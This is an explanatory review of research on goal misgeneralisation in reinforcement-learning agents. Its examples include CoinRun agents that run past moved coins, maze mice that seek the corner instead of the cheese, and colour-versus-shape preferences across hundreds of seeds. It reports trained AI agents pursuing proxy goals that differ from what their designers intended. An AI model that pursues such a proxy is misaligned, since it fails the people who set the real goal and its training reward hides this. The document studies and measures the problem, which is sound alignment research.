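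A *device* description lists a system's reactions, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An *agent* description names a goal and assumes that the system pursues it fairly well. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device. The move-proposing network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to describe as an agent, since "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe either way.

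The test then has five steps:

1. Record the path τ, meaning the sequence of positions and moves.

2. Calculate the probability of the path if the system is an agent. Give each possible goal R a prior weight η(R), and solve the maze for that goal. Assume that the system makes one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move otherwise. Nobody knows how careful the system is, so average over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Then average over the goals. The result is the agent mixture, p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R).

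3. Do the same for devices. A device chooses its move from the kind of cell in front of it and its previous move, with occasional errors. Averaging over possible devices *d* gives the device mixture, p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d).

4. Compare the two. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev). Langosco and colleagues speak of goal misgeneralisation if p_agt is larger than p_dev on average and the reward is low.

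5. Find the likeliest goal by weighting each one according to p(τ | R) η(R). For a corner-seeking mouse, most of the weight should fall on the corner.

In an invented example, a mouse crosses an open room in ten moves to the right, and there are 100 possible goals. If each move is the only best one for a goal straight ahead, the path has a probability of 1/11 under that goal, averaged over ε. Multiplying by the goal's prior weight of 1/100 gives 1/1,100. In Orseau and colleagues' version, the probability under a device is 1/4 for the first move and 1/220 for making the same move nine times in the same circumstances, or 1/880 in total. The two explanations are almost equally good, so a straight run is weak evidence of a goal. The test needs paths with turns that a simple reaction would not predict.

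Orseau and colleagues tried the method on hand-made paths in a small gridworld with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. It classified a system that ran in circles for 25 steps as a device, along with one that followed walls. It classified a system that went straight to a balloon as an agent. It also classified one that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away as an agent, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident.

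Langosco and colleagues applied the test to their own scripted cases in a 20-by-20 grid. They treated every accessible cell as a possible goal and weighted all the goals equally. A lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training: goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
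| Goal misgeneralisation: goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure: moves at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust: goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test separates the capability failure from the other three cases as intended. But the probability of 0.0674 does not mean that reflexes explain the wandering well, because guessing 50 moves at random among four directions gives a value of 50 × ln 4 ≈ 69.3, almost the same as the device column. The device description is more probable because the agent description fits slightly worse. An experimenter should report both likelihoods along with the value for random guessing, since the probability alone makes an aimless path look mechanical.

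### Limits of the test

These paths were scripted, so they show only that the formula can sort cases built to be different. A trained network may behave less tidily, for instance by pursuing one goal and then another. When Orseau and colleagues tested a path that headed for one balloon and then another, the device description beat any single goal (64 to 92 on the scale above). Once they allowed agents to switch goals, the agent description improved to 30 and won easily. Langosco and colleagues did not allow switching, so their version could misclassify a mouse that visits the corner and then goes for the cheese.

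Langosco and colleagues say that it is generally hard to define a useful prior over goals. In a 20-by-20 grid, equal weights on up to 400 cells add about 6 to the score of any one goal. If the list also included every ordered pair of cells, for agents that visit one and then another, there would be about 160,000 goals and the added amount would be about 12. The misgeneralising path's margin of 16 is probably large enough to absorb this, but a short path's margin might not be. If the list were broad enough to include "stay at this wall", the test could even classify a stuck mouse as an agent.

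Their other main limit is computation, because the test has to solve the environment for every goal, which quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments. They also considered training a separate agent on each possible reward and checking how often it produced the observed path, but this is also intractable in practice. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their original method only in small gridworlds. For CoinRun and the larger mazes, Langosco and colleagues relied on outcomes and on watching what the agents did.

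A later measure, from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), does not need a list of devices. It compares how well a goal predicts behaviour with how well random guessing does. In the paper's example, a mouse chooses once between left and right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

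To test for goal misgeneralisation, one could calculate this score for both the cheese and the corner on the same distinguishing levels. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese would also score 0.69 for it, unless the experimenter makes the score negative when the mouse does worse than chance, an option MacDermott and colleagues suggest. The score also compares behaviour with chance, not with reflexes, so a simple habit that happens to lead to the corner can score as highly as a flexible search for it.

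*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that any such number can be objective, whether it comes from behavioural tests or from tests of a system's internals. Orseau and colleagues would partly agree, since they call their probability subjective and make it depend on the observer's prior. This is a smaller problem for maze experiments, because an experimenter can count how often a mouse goes to the cheese or the corner without settling whether the mouse really has a goal.

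### How low is "low reward"?

In the gridworld results, the misgeneralising path and the robust path both have a probability of 0.9999, so only the reward distinguishes them. Whether a path is classed as misgeneralising therefore depends on what reward counts as "low", which the definition does not specify. Marklund and colleagues criticise this omission and survey several possible reference values from related work.

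Besides regret, they consider the worst possible return. This describes a capable agent trying to do damage, whereas the usual worry about misaligned AI is damage as a by-product of some other goal. A random agent's return means different things in different environments. Random actions would hardly change anything in the building game Minecraft, but they might wreck another environment.

Marklund and colleagues propose two values instead. *Baseline value*, V∅, is the value if nobody deploys the agent, and anything below it is harmful. *Orthogonal value*, V⊥, is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want, roughly as if the benefits of earlier human work had disappeared. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η if

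V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

In the example, a gridworld where a person has already been improving the situation, V∅ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0. An agent that scored 3.9 would have undone half of the benefit.

Baseline value is easy to apply to the mouse. With no mouse in the maze, the return is 0. If moves carry no penalty, a mouse that sits in the corner also gets 0, so it is useless but harmless, even though its regret is nearly 1. If each move carries a penalty of 0.1, it gets −20, and the designer would have done better not to run it. Orthogonal value is harder to apply. A freshly generated maze contains no earlier work for the mouse to undo, and Marklund and colleagues calculate the value exactly only in a gridworld they designed for the purpose. For Minecraft, they argue informally that it would amount to losing the city a player had built.

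Their scale measures harm, not whether behaviour follows the reward. The runner earns 4.0 in levels where having no agent would earn 0, so it counts as beneficial relative to that baseline. But it collects most of its coins by accident, and an experimenter who suspected goal misgeneralisation only when returns fell below the baseline would never notice this.

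## Building a test with a perfect proxy

When the proxy is perfect, evidence about which goal an agent has learned can come only from the test and from examining the agent. The best-known case is CoinRun.

### A coin at the end of every level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the far left of each level and has to get past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills it, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents play levels they have never seen. The coin was already at the far right in that version, so the proxy existed before the game was used to test for goal misgeneralisation.

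Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey did not change the training game. They trained their agent with PPO on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The agent saw the screen's pixels one frame at a time and had no memory of earlier frames. For the test, they generated new levels with randomly placed coins and changed nothing else.

In the new levels, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. It ran into some coins on the way, slightly more than the coin-blind baseline predicts.

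Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory. They averaged the results over ten networks, each tested on 1,000 episodes. These agents also ran to the end of the level, and earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible as when it was visible. The result therefore doesn't depend on PPO or on the agent forgetting a coin it has just passed.

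The raw rate of coins collected can overstate how much an agent pursues coins. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in *CoinRun* as a comparison for a method developed by the company Aligned AI. It took the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A policy that ignored the screen and cycled at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right took it in 55.50%. The standard error of the difference is about 0.3 percentage points, so the gap of 3.63 points is not sampling noise. But the gap could arise without the trained agent pursuing coins, because it is better at avoiding monsters and lava and so gets further.

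Armstrong and colleagues then watched the agent play, and in one level saw it jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it. Their rates differ considerably from those in the original experiment, and one of the original researchers confirmed to them that the two teams had used different baselines. The 55.50% figure is more useful for anyone building a new test. If more than half the coins lie where a blind policy will hit them, the test can only weakly distinguish the two goals. Placing coins off the usual route, but still within reach, would distinguish them better.

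### Cheese in the corner of every maze

For their maze experiment, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey had to create the proxy themselves. In the original game, the cheese is at a random spot. They fixed it in the upper right corner for training and used the original game as the test. The trained mouse ignored the cheese and found its way through unfamiliar mazes to the empty corner.

The maze has a technical advantage over CoinRun because an experimenter can calculate from the layout how often a mouse that heads straight for the corner will get the cheese by accident. In CoinRun, the experimenter has to estimate this rate from an agent's paths. The maze game builds its walls with Kruskal's algorithm, which connects cells one at a time and never closes a loop, so there is exactly one route between any two cells. The mouse gets the cheese only if the cheese is on its route to the corner. If that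 route covers 30 of the 120 cells where the cheese could be, for example, the mouse will get it a quarter of the time.

The maze also gives better evidence of skill than CoinRun, where an agent can get a long way by holding right and jumping at the correct moments. A mouse that only moved up and right would get stuck in the first dead end, because the route to the corner often leads away from it.

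Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey suggest that agents prefer "go to the end" and "go to the corner" because these goals are simple in terms of actions, roughly "move as far right as possible". This explanation fits CoinRun well but is less convincing for the maze, where the mouse has to solve the maze to reach either the corner or the cheese. Going to the corner spares the mouse from having to find the cheese on the screen, so the advantage may lie in perception more than in action.

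### Is the failure built in?

Repeating a perfect-proxy experiment over enough networks to rule out chance can show which goal a learner's inductive bias favours when the reward doesn't distinguish the intended goal from its proxy. Such biases can produce quite consistent preferences. Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices between pairs. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, although the training reward didn't require this consistency.

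The experiment can't show that the CoinRun agent ignored evidence that the goal was the coin rather than the end of the level, since its training contained none. An obvious objection is that the designers made two goals indistinguishable, privately decided that one was correct, and then reported a failure when the agent learned the other. If they had wanted an agent that finishes levels, running past the coin would have counted as success and stopping for it as misgeneralisation. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey accept that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pick out the coin. They reply that this is the difficulty, since the reward in more realistic environments may also fail to identify the goal.

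I think a better reply is that a designer wouldn't notice.

 

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained a CoinRun agent for about two billion steps, until it failed only about one level in 200, and then published the network. When the moved-coin researchers ran that network in their own levels, it ignored the coin and went to the end, as their own agent had. Its score on ordinary levels did not reveal this, and more training on those levels would not have either.

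The objection still limits what we can conclude from the result. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey say their experiments show that such failures exist, but don't prove that they will occur in problems people care about. A perfect-proxy test gives little evidence of how often two goals earn exactly the same reward in real training.

Armstrong and colleagues had their agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward there. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for going right, and a person chose between them by looking at two images. After further training on the chosen function, the agent took the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that maximised the average of the two functions, with no human choice, took it in 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check these figures. But the test's design makes some extra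 information or assumption necessary, because both functions fit the training rewards equally well.

### Which proxy did the agent learn?

If the agent runs past the coin, "get the coin" is not a good description of its behaviour, but several other descriptions still fit. Two of them predict different behaviour if the agent can walk through the wall at the end of the level.

| Candidate goal | Coin moved, solid end wall | Coin moved, permeable end wall |
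|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Runs to the wall | Stops at the wall |
| Move right | Runs to the wall | Passes through the wall |

In the 2022 version of their work, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey's team built levels with a permeable end wall. The agent passed through the wall in all 114 trials, so the true rate of stopping is probably below 3%. "Move right" therefore describes the agent's movements better than "reach the end wall".

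This inference has a gap, though. In training, the episode ended as soon as the agent touched the coin, so it never had to stop at the wall. An agent that was heading for the wall might run through it because it had never learned to stop. It would help to know whether the agent ever turned back.

The team also examined the network's estimates of future reward. PPO trains a network with two outputs. The *actor* gives the probability of each move, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, PPO uses the critic's estimate to judge whether a move turned out better than expected. When the agent plays, only the actor chooses the moves, so the two outputs can respond to different things.

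To find out what the critic had learned, the team compared its value estimates with and without a coin (n = 950) and plotted them during a test run. In that run, the estimate rose much more when the agent was about to reach the far wall than in response to the coin. The actor and critic thus appear to have learned different proxies, with the critic's estimates linked to the agent's approach to the wall and the actor moving right even when the wall no longer stops it.

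The actor and critic could each rely on a different shortcut because they have different jobs. The critic has to predict reward, and in training a wall at the edge of the screen meant that reward was close. The actor has to obtain the reward, and moving right did that. The coin, the wall and the right-hand end always appeared together, so training never revealed the difference. An experimenter therefore can't conclude from high value estimates near an object that the agent will go to it.

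### Looking inside the network

*Attribution* methods estimate how much each part of an input, or of a network's internal activity, contributed to an output. Hilton and colleagues applied one to their CoinRun agent's critic at the third of five convolutional layers, where they found features that respond to recognisable objects such as buzzsaws, enemies and coins. Coins usually had positive attribution, meaning they raised the critic's estimate of the agent's chance of finishing the level. In one frame, the network apparently mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for one step.

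The attribution in that study doesn't show that the agent valued coins and would pursue them, and the same network later ran past them. There are at least two reasons to be cautious. The attribution was for the critic, while the actor chooses the moves. Hilton and colleagues also computed it in levels where coins and long walls always appear together, a problem they warn about themselves. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or 3% for the coin and −1% for the wall, with much the same effect. The perfect proxy that prevents the reward from revealing the agent's goal also makes attribution ambiguous, as long as the experimenter looks only at training levels.

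Hilton and colleagues tested some features by editing the agent's weights to make it blind to them. When it was blind to buzzsaws, the share of levels it failed by hitting one rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. Making it blind to left-moving enemies raised the share it failed by hitting one of them from 0.16% to 4.69%. They made no such edit for coins. If an agent blind to coins had still finished levels as before, that would have been a warning about its goal, and no one would have had to move a coin to get it.

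In the later work, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey made attribution maps for their own agent in both training and test levels by measuring how sensitive the critic's output was to each pixel. The end wall had a large influence in both kinds of level, while the coin, enemies and buzzsaws had a large influence only occasionally. The direction of the influence was often hard to interpret. For example, buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the critic's estimate. The team therefore relied on the size of the influence, and concluded only that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin, which might still matter somewhat.

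They also applied the tools from *Understanding RL Vision* to levels with moved coins, where the coin generally no longer had positive attribution. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the earlier network was trained on a slightly different version of CoinRun, so the test levels differed from its training levels in more than the position of the coin. They also used the test levels to select which internal features to display, so a coin feature could have been active without being selected.

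In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a fixed-coin agent ask for help. When the agent was uncertain enough about its next move, a second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, chose the move instead. Over 1,000 test levels, the first agent asked most often at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin. It rarely asked when it reached a coin in the middle of a level, although it had never seen one there in training. Its uncertainty was a poor guide to when it needed help, and asking at random moments worked better.

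They then trained two controllers, directly on the test levels, to decide when the second agent should take over. One received the raw screen, and it switched to the second agent in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the first agent's internal features, from the network's second-to-last layer. It switched in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues take this to suggest that the first agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

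That may be too strong, because Hilton and colleagues found their coin feature in a middle layer of a different network, and a network could detect coins in its early layers and discard the information before the second-to-last layer. But if Trinh and colleagues are right, their agent resembles the mouse that never learned to recognise cheese, and its failure might count as a failure of capability under Shah and colleagues' definition.

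### A policy that people can read

Most of these difficulties come from the policy being a large neural network. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a *decision tree* as the policy. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the observation that leads to a move. Other researchers often train a neural network first and then fit a tree to it, but the tree can behave quite differently from the network it is meant to explain. The paper's method, SYMPOL, trains the tree directly with PPO, so people can read the same rules that choose the moves. After pruning, SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average.

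Marton and colleagues tried the tree on DistShift, a small gridworld where the agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal square. In training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. The tree solved this level consistently, with an average reward of 0.939, compared with 0.951 for an ordinary neural network. When they read the tree, they found that it had essentially learned not to step into lava and to keep an empty space on the agent's left, which amounts to following the wall. It had not learned to find the goal square or to get around lava.

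The researchers could therefore predict a failure before testing the agent on any changed level. When they placed the goal and the lava at random, the agent got stuck, as predicted. Policies that people can't read failed in the same way. However, a tree trained on randomised levels learned to avoid lava, recognise the goal and walk into it.

Marton and colleagues present this as a case of goal misgeneralisation, and Marton (2026) repeats this description in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*. The evidence fits a capability failure at least as well. The CoinRun agent reached the end of unfamiliar levels and the mouse reached the corner of unfamiliar mazes, whereas this agent got stuck. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use two checks. The tree passes the one on non-distinguishing levels, though only on the level it trained on, and for the other there is no sign of a high proxy return.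 One fixed layout also provides too little variety to produce robust skills. "Follow the wall, avoid lava" is a set of reactions, much like the wall-follower that Orseau and colleagues' test classified as a device.

Moving the goal and the lava together makes the result harder to interpret. An experimenter could first move only the goal. If the agent still walked to the empty corner, that would look more like the maze result, although a memorised route would produce the same path. To distinguish a memorised route from a misgeneralised goal, the experimenter could also vary the walls and the starting cell while keeping the old corner reachable. An agent that had learned to navigate to the wrong goal would still find the corner, while one that had only memorised a route would get stuck.

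The tree is still useful here, because the researchers used it to choose which changes to try. But reading it depends on the observation being simple. The DistShift agent sees a three-by-three patch of squares, and each split in the tree depends on whether a particular object is in a particular square. A CoinRun frame in Hilton and colleagues' set-up has 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers, and a tree that split on them one at a time would be far harder to connect to coins and walls.

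## Testing competing visual cues across many trained agents

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, the proxy was a place, but it can also be a feature of the goal object. If every goal in training is both yellow and line-shaped, an agent earns the same reward whether it learns to go to yellow things or to lines. To find out which rule it follows, an experimenter can replace the original object with two new ones that each have only one of these features. Psychologists use this *forced-choice* design with children. They teach a new word for an unfamiliar object, then ask whether the word also applies to an object of the same shape or to one of the same colour.

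Choosing the yellow object is misgeneralisation only if the designer intended the goal to be lines, just as the judgement in CoinRun depends on whether the designer intended the goal to be the coin.

### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also placed at random so that a habit of moving in one direction would not favour either object. The agent sometimes got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it usually went to the gem, doing so 89% of the time over 102 trials (95% confidence interval roughly 82% to 94%). In the 2021 forum version of the work, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey's team instead describe training the agent on a yellow gem and offering it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, so in both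 versions the agent usually chose the object that matched its training target in colour over the one that matched in shape.

The 89% figure excludes trials in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Conversely, if the gem lies on the only route to the line, an agent heading for the line reaches the gem first, and the trial counts in favour of colour whatever the agent was pursuing.

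### Making both objects visible

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) report a more serious problem, which they found when they tried to reproduce the result with the original code. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, which are 25 cells wide, each cell shrinks to two or three pixels a side. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished completely about half the time, and the gem about 20% of the time. When the objects remained visible, they were one to four coloured pixels.

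In about half the trials, then, the agent may have gone to the gem because it could not see the line. An agent that often can't see its goal in training may also learn a fallback, such as following the left wall, which would affect its choices in the test. The objects also had smaller flaws. The yellow line and the gem were slightly different shades, and the red line had a few yellow pixels.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze. It is always five cells by five, with each cell about 13 pixels on a side, and it has no dead ends, so the agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. They redrew the objects in pure colours and ended the episode when the agent reached either one. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

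They measured skill by average episode length. A trained agent takes about 4 steps to reach an object, and a random one takes 96. They measured preference by how often the agent reached each object first. To allow for accidental contact, they tested an agent in levels with a yellow line and an invisible object, and it stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time. An agent that always heads for the gem would therefore reach it first in only about 80% of levels in this maze, so they treat 80% as a full preference.

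### One procedure, a hundred networks

The first agent they trained preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original study. They then repeated the training 100 times, changing only the *random seed*, the number the computer uses to generate the network's starting weights and the training levels. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 levels. Most preferred the gem strongly and kept their skill, but several had no preference.

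When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents went to the line, while others still went to the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their skill. If these agents had simply favoured colour over shape, changing the line from red to green should have made little difference, since neither is yellow.

The explanation lies in how a computer stores colour. The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, called *channels*, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so a yellow line on a black background shows up in both the red and green channels, and an agent can find it using either one. Suppose that an agent uses only one channel and, when it sees two objects there, goes to the one shaped like its training goal.

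| Choice | Agent that uses the red channel | Agent that uses the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Sees both and goes to the line | Sees only the gem and goes to it |
| Green line or yellow gem | Sees only the gem and goes to it | Sees both and goes to the line |
| Red line or green line | Goes to the red line | Goes to the green line |

The green-channel agent follows the same rule in both choices, but a tester who gave it only the first would conclude that it chooses by colour, and one who gave it only the second would conclude that it chooses by shape.

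To test this account, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents with plain black backgrounds. The game's background textures contain unequal amounts of red, green and blue, which might make one channel more useful than another. Without the textures, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. Given a choice between a red and a green line, the agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference, as one would expect of agents that use both channels. Agents that preferred the green line to the red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line (R² = 0.56).

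That is good evidence that the channel matters, but it leaves a lot unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape. In a further experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents on a pure red line, which appears in only one channel on a black background, and expected no misgeneralisation. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half chose the line and half the gem. An agent that used only the red channel would have seen a line and a gem of equal brightness, so it should have chosen the line, the shape it was trained on.

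Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain this, but another of their results may be a clue. When the same agents chose between a red line and a blue or green one, some reached the red line first in more than 80% of levels, more often than accidental contact should allow. These agents may have been avoiding the other line, perhaps because it looked like a wall to them. Yellow also contains green, so some agents may have avoided the yellow line for the same reason, but nobody has tested this.

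### Naming the proxy

The agent may have learned a rule that fits neither of the experimenter's categories, "colour" and "shape". For example, "go to yellow things" and "go to whatever is bright in the green channel" predict the same choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Their predictions differ only when the experimenter offers a green line or a white gem.

One pair of test objects is therefore rarely enough. An experimenter who thinks that an agent follows colour should vary the competing object's colour and check whether the preference persists. It also helps to look at the observation as the network receives it, after any shrinking and split into channels, because the vanishing line and the channel effect are easy to see there but almost impossible to spot in the full-size picture.

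Vision researchers have had similar trouble with *cue-conflict* images, which combine, say, the outline of a boat with the texture of a chair. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) criticises these tests because the texture half of an image often retains colour and pieces of outline, and because a choice between two cues ignores any third cue. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) adds that the tests measure which cue dominates when the two disagree, not how much a network ordinarily depends on each. In the maze, one could check dependence by offering the red line alone. An agent that still reaches it in about four steps can use shape, even if it prefers yellow when it can choose.

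### Rare outcomes among 512 agents

Some of the agents behaved unlike any of the others, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 more to look for more such outliers. These agents learned to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three colour channels, so there are more ways to solve the task. The researchers then tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels for each pair.

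Agent 439 was the only one of the 512 that both strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was highly capable. Agent 2875 did worse than a random agent when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but clearly preferred purple lines. Agent 2505 was highly capable in every test and had no colour preference. All three were trained with the same procedure and had learned the same task.

The researchers found these cases by searching a large table of results for oddities, and such a search will always find some. One agent seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but the researchers think this was probably a statistical accident because its preferences were all between 45% and 50%. Chance can't explain a strong preference, because the standard error over 1,000 levels is at most 1.6 percentage points.

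The frequency of such agents is much less certain. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. If the rate is 1 in 500, a study with ten seeds has a 2% chance of including such an agent, and a 95% chance would take about 1,500 seeds. Testing a handful of networks can show what a training method usually produces, but it can't rule out that the method occasionally produces one with a different goal.

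Seeds also affect image classifiers. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave the psychologists' test to networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One network matched objects by shape 68% of the time on one set of pictures and 97% on another. Networks that differed only in their seeds varied greatly in how strongly they favoured shape, although they classified ordinary photographs about equally well.

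### Scoring 24 objects

Brown and Young varied the training goal instead of the seed. Their agents learned to find an object that was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring. They trained one agent on each of the 12 possible goals, then made eight copies of every agent and trained each copy on a second goal, which could be any of the four shapes in red or black. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in the main analysis. Adding agents trained with a *distractor*, a worthless second object in the maze, brought the total to 298.

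The test objects included one new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects and 276 pairs, and every agent faced every pair 100 times.

To summarise the results, Brown and Young used the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. Each object gets a score V, and the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

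Equal scores mean an even chance, and a 400-point lead for A means that the agent chooses A ten times out of eleven. "Neither object" is also a competitor, with its score fixed at 0. The mouse in the earlier example reached a cross first in 10 episodes, a ring first in 5 and neither in 85. From this pair alone, the cross would score about −372 and the ring about −492. The 120-point gap corresponds to the two-to-one preference for crosses, and both scores are negative because the mouse usually reaches neither.

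No set of such scores could describe an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. To check whether scores could describe the agents' choices, Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and predicted the rest. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. This figure excludes near-ties, in which the two rates differed by less than ten percentage points.

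Orderly preferences don't show that the agents represent objects as people do, because an agent that always went to the brightest thing in the green channel would also have perfectly orderly preferences.

A feature's score is the average score of all objects that have it. The agents generally preferred shape to colour, but not in every case. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and cared only weakly about diamonds. Agents trained on black goals relied on shape. The walls were also black, so colour was a poor guide to the goal.

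One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued both blue and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and limited how much it learned to value the new one. For example, after training on a red cross, an agent that had already learned to pursue a red object of another shape valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start.

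The training curves suggest why. An agent's reward usually drops when the goal changes, then recovers. In some sequences where the goals shared a feature, the reward didn't drop because the agent already went to the new goal. It was earning the reward by going to red things, so it had little to gain from learning about crosses.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training sequence alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the real network, which has 4.8 million weights, with a simulated agent that has only ten adjustable numbers, called latent variables.

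1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one entry for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and 0 everywhere else.

2. Give the simulated agent ten numbers **w**, and let the value of an object be v(φ) = φ · S**w**. The *saliency matrix* S is a ten-by-ten table. It controls how quickly each feature gains value in training and how far training on one feature spills over to others.

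3. Turn values into choices. Given objects *a* and *b*, the agent reaches *a* first with probability e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

4. Simulate training on a goal *g* by adjusting **w** in small steps that increase the probability of reaching the goal, plus τ times the *entropy* of that probability. Entropy is highest when the agent is equally likely to succeed or fail, so this term stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. If there is no distractor, the adjustments stop when the goal's value reaches 1/τ.

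5. If there is a second stage, start it from the **w** that the first stage produced.

Without distractors, a formula gives approximately the result of a whole stage:

**w**_new = **w**_old + [(1/τ − φ_g · S**w**_old) / ‖Sᵀφ_g‖²] Sᵀφ_g.

The numerator is how far the goal's current value falls short of the target. The settings of **w** that give the goal its target value form a flat surface, and training moves **w** to the nearest point on it, which is called a *projection*. A second stage of training projects the result onto a second surface.

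In an invented example with two features, red and cross, S multiplies red by 1 and cross by 2 with no spillover, the target 1/τ is 2, and **w** starts at (0, 0). For a red cross, Sᵀφ is (1, 2) and its squared length is 5. The shortfall is 2, so **w** becomes (2/5) × (1, 2) = (0.4, 0.8). Red is then worth 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 and the cross shape 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, which add up to the target of 2. The cross shape is worth four times as much as red, although its saliency is only twice as high, because saliency affects both the learned weight and the value computed from it.

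Suppose that the agent first trains on a red patch with no shape, which raises the value of red to 2. When the agent then trains on a red cross, red already supplies the full target value. The shortfall is 0, so the value of the cross shape stays at 0. In the reverse order, training on the red cross first gives red a value of 0.4 and the cross shape 1.6. The red patch then raises red to 2 and leaves the cross shape at 1.6. Whether the agent values crosses therefore depends only on the order of the two goals. The effect is less complete in the actual maze because every object has a shape that takes up some of the value.

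Brown and Young fitted S, τ and a shared starting value for **w**, 57 numbers in all, to their agents' choices. They then tested the model on training sequences left out of the fitting. The loss below measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones.

| Version of the model | Loss on held-out sequences |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 |
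| No spillover between features | 0.179 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 |
| Gives all three outcomes equal probability | 0.368 |

Leaving out the first stage makes the predictions much worse, which supports the claim that early goals persist. Ignoring the order of the stages makes hardly any difference, so order accounts for only a small part of the overall variation. The effect of order was clearer in a harder test, where Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict those with two. The full model's loss was 0.185, compared with 0.202 for the version that ignores order.

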